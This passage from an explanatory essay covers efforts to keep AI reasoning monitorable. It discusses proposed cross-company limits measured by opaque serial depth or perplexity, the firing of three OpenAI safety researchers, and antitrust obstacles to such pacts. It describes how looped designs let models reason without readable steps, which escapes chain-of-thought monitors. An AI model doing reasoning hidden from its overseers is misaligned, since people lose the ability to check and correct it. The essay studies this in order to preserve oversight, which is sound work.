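Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper. After Astra's release, he said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". His colleague Mikita Balesni was already working with people at other organisations on commitments to prevent such a race.

Such a commitment needs a measure that companies can check without seeing each other's designs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two colleagues suggested opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. In the earlier example, the depth is 100 steps for the ordinary model and 1,000 for the looped one. An outside body would verify each company's figure, so rivals could trust it without learning how the model worked. The sealed earthquake recorders that scientists discussed at Pugwash in 1962 had a similar purpose. Rohin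 Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have also called for preserving transparent designs, through company commitments or possibly regulation.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different common measure, perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code and that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations. Pachocki wants companies to compare such figures and use them in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

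Models with lower perplexity can do more unwritten reasoning, so an agreement between companies not to go below a set perplexity would slow the loss of monitorability as well as the general pace of AI. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also published perplexity figures. But a model with a looped design can do more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity predicts, so companies would need a separate limit on designs. They would also need a common text to test on, since rivals cannot run their models on OpenAI's private code.

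### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak and Balesni were the 2025 paper's lead authors, and Wang was a co-author. Wang also led work on OpenAI's safety cases and says she coined the term "pacing".

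A week later they replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each of them:

- **Korbak** had dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that the company was still writing its rules for such work at the time, and that he had tried to follow them.
- **Balesni** had discussed monitorability commitments with outsiders. He said that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers, and that he understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work.
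- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, accidentally opened a sensitive message when it did not, and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking the story about Astra's design to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that the leak had undermined their own efforts to agree on limits with other companies.

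OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but in Korbak and Balesni's case both accounts could be largely true. A company can have a strict written policy while its staff, with their managers' knowledge, follow a looser norm. OpenAI may have started enforcing its written policy without warning, in which case the two broke the policy while doing what was normal at the company. The letter describes the likely effect on colleagues: "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

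The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI continued that work, choosing METR for its pilot in November, but the pilot gave evaluators much less access than Sam Altman had promised. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic kept telling reporters about their safety concerns that month, mostly anonymously. Such complaints can warn the public, but people have to identify themselves to negotiate a shared limit.

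### Permission and protection

Soviet scientists attended Pugwash with their government's permission and under its control. That control also protected them, because their superiors could hardly object to a meeting that the superiors themselves had arranged. Many Western participants were academics whose universities had no stake in keeping the subject secret.

An AI researcher who talks to people at a rival company gets permission from her own employer, which competes with them. Balesni believed he had his managers' permission, but it was informal, and he still lost his job. Whistleblower laws would offer little help, since discussing a possible agreement with a rival is not the same as reporting a danger to the authorities.

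AI designs are also harder to discuss safely than missile defences were at Pugwash, where a physicist could explain the dangers without describing any particular missile. Researchers who want to rule out certain AI designs have to say which ones, and may reveal what their company is building. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share details of its designs with evaluators where they are highly relevant to risk, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Companies could reduce the danger to their staff by stating in writing, before such talks, who may attend and what they may disclose. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

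### Competition law

Even if every employer approved, an agreement might be illegal. American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and good intentions alone do not excuse them. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule against competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do poor and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck the rule down and rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. An agreement among AI companies to avoid a more efficient design could face the same objection, since customers might pay more for slower models.

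European officials have also punished agreements about technology. In 2021 they fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because the carmakers, together with Daimler, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could argue that, unlike the carmakers, they were agreeing to do more for the public. But they would still be taking a legal risk, and emails between their researchers could become evidence against them.

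Agreeing on how to measure monitorability is probably much safer than agreeing on which designs to avoid, especially if the standard is open and each company decides for itself what to build. A binding limit would be safest as a law, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.
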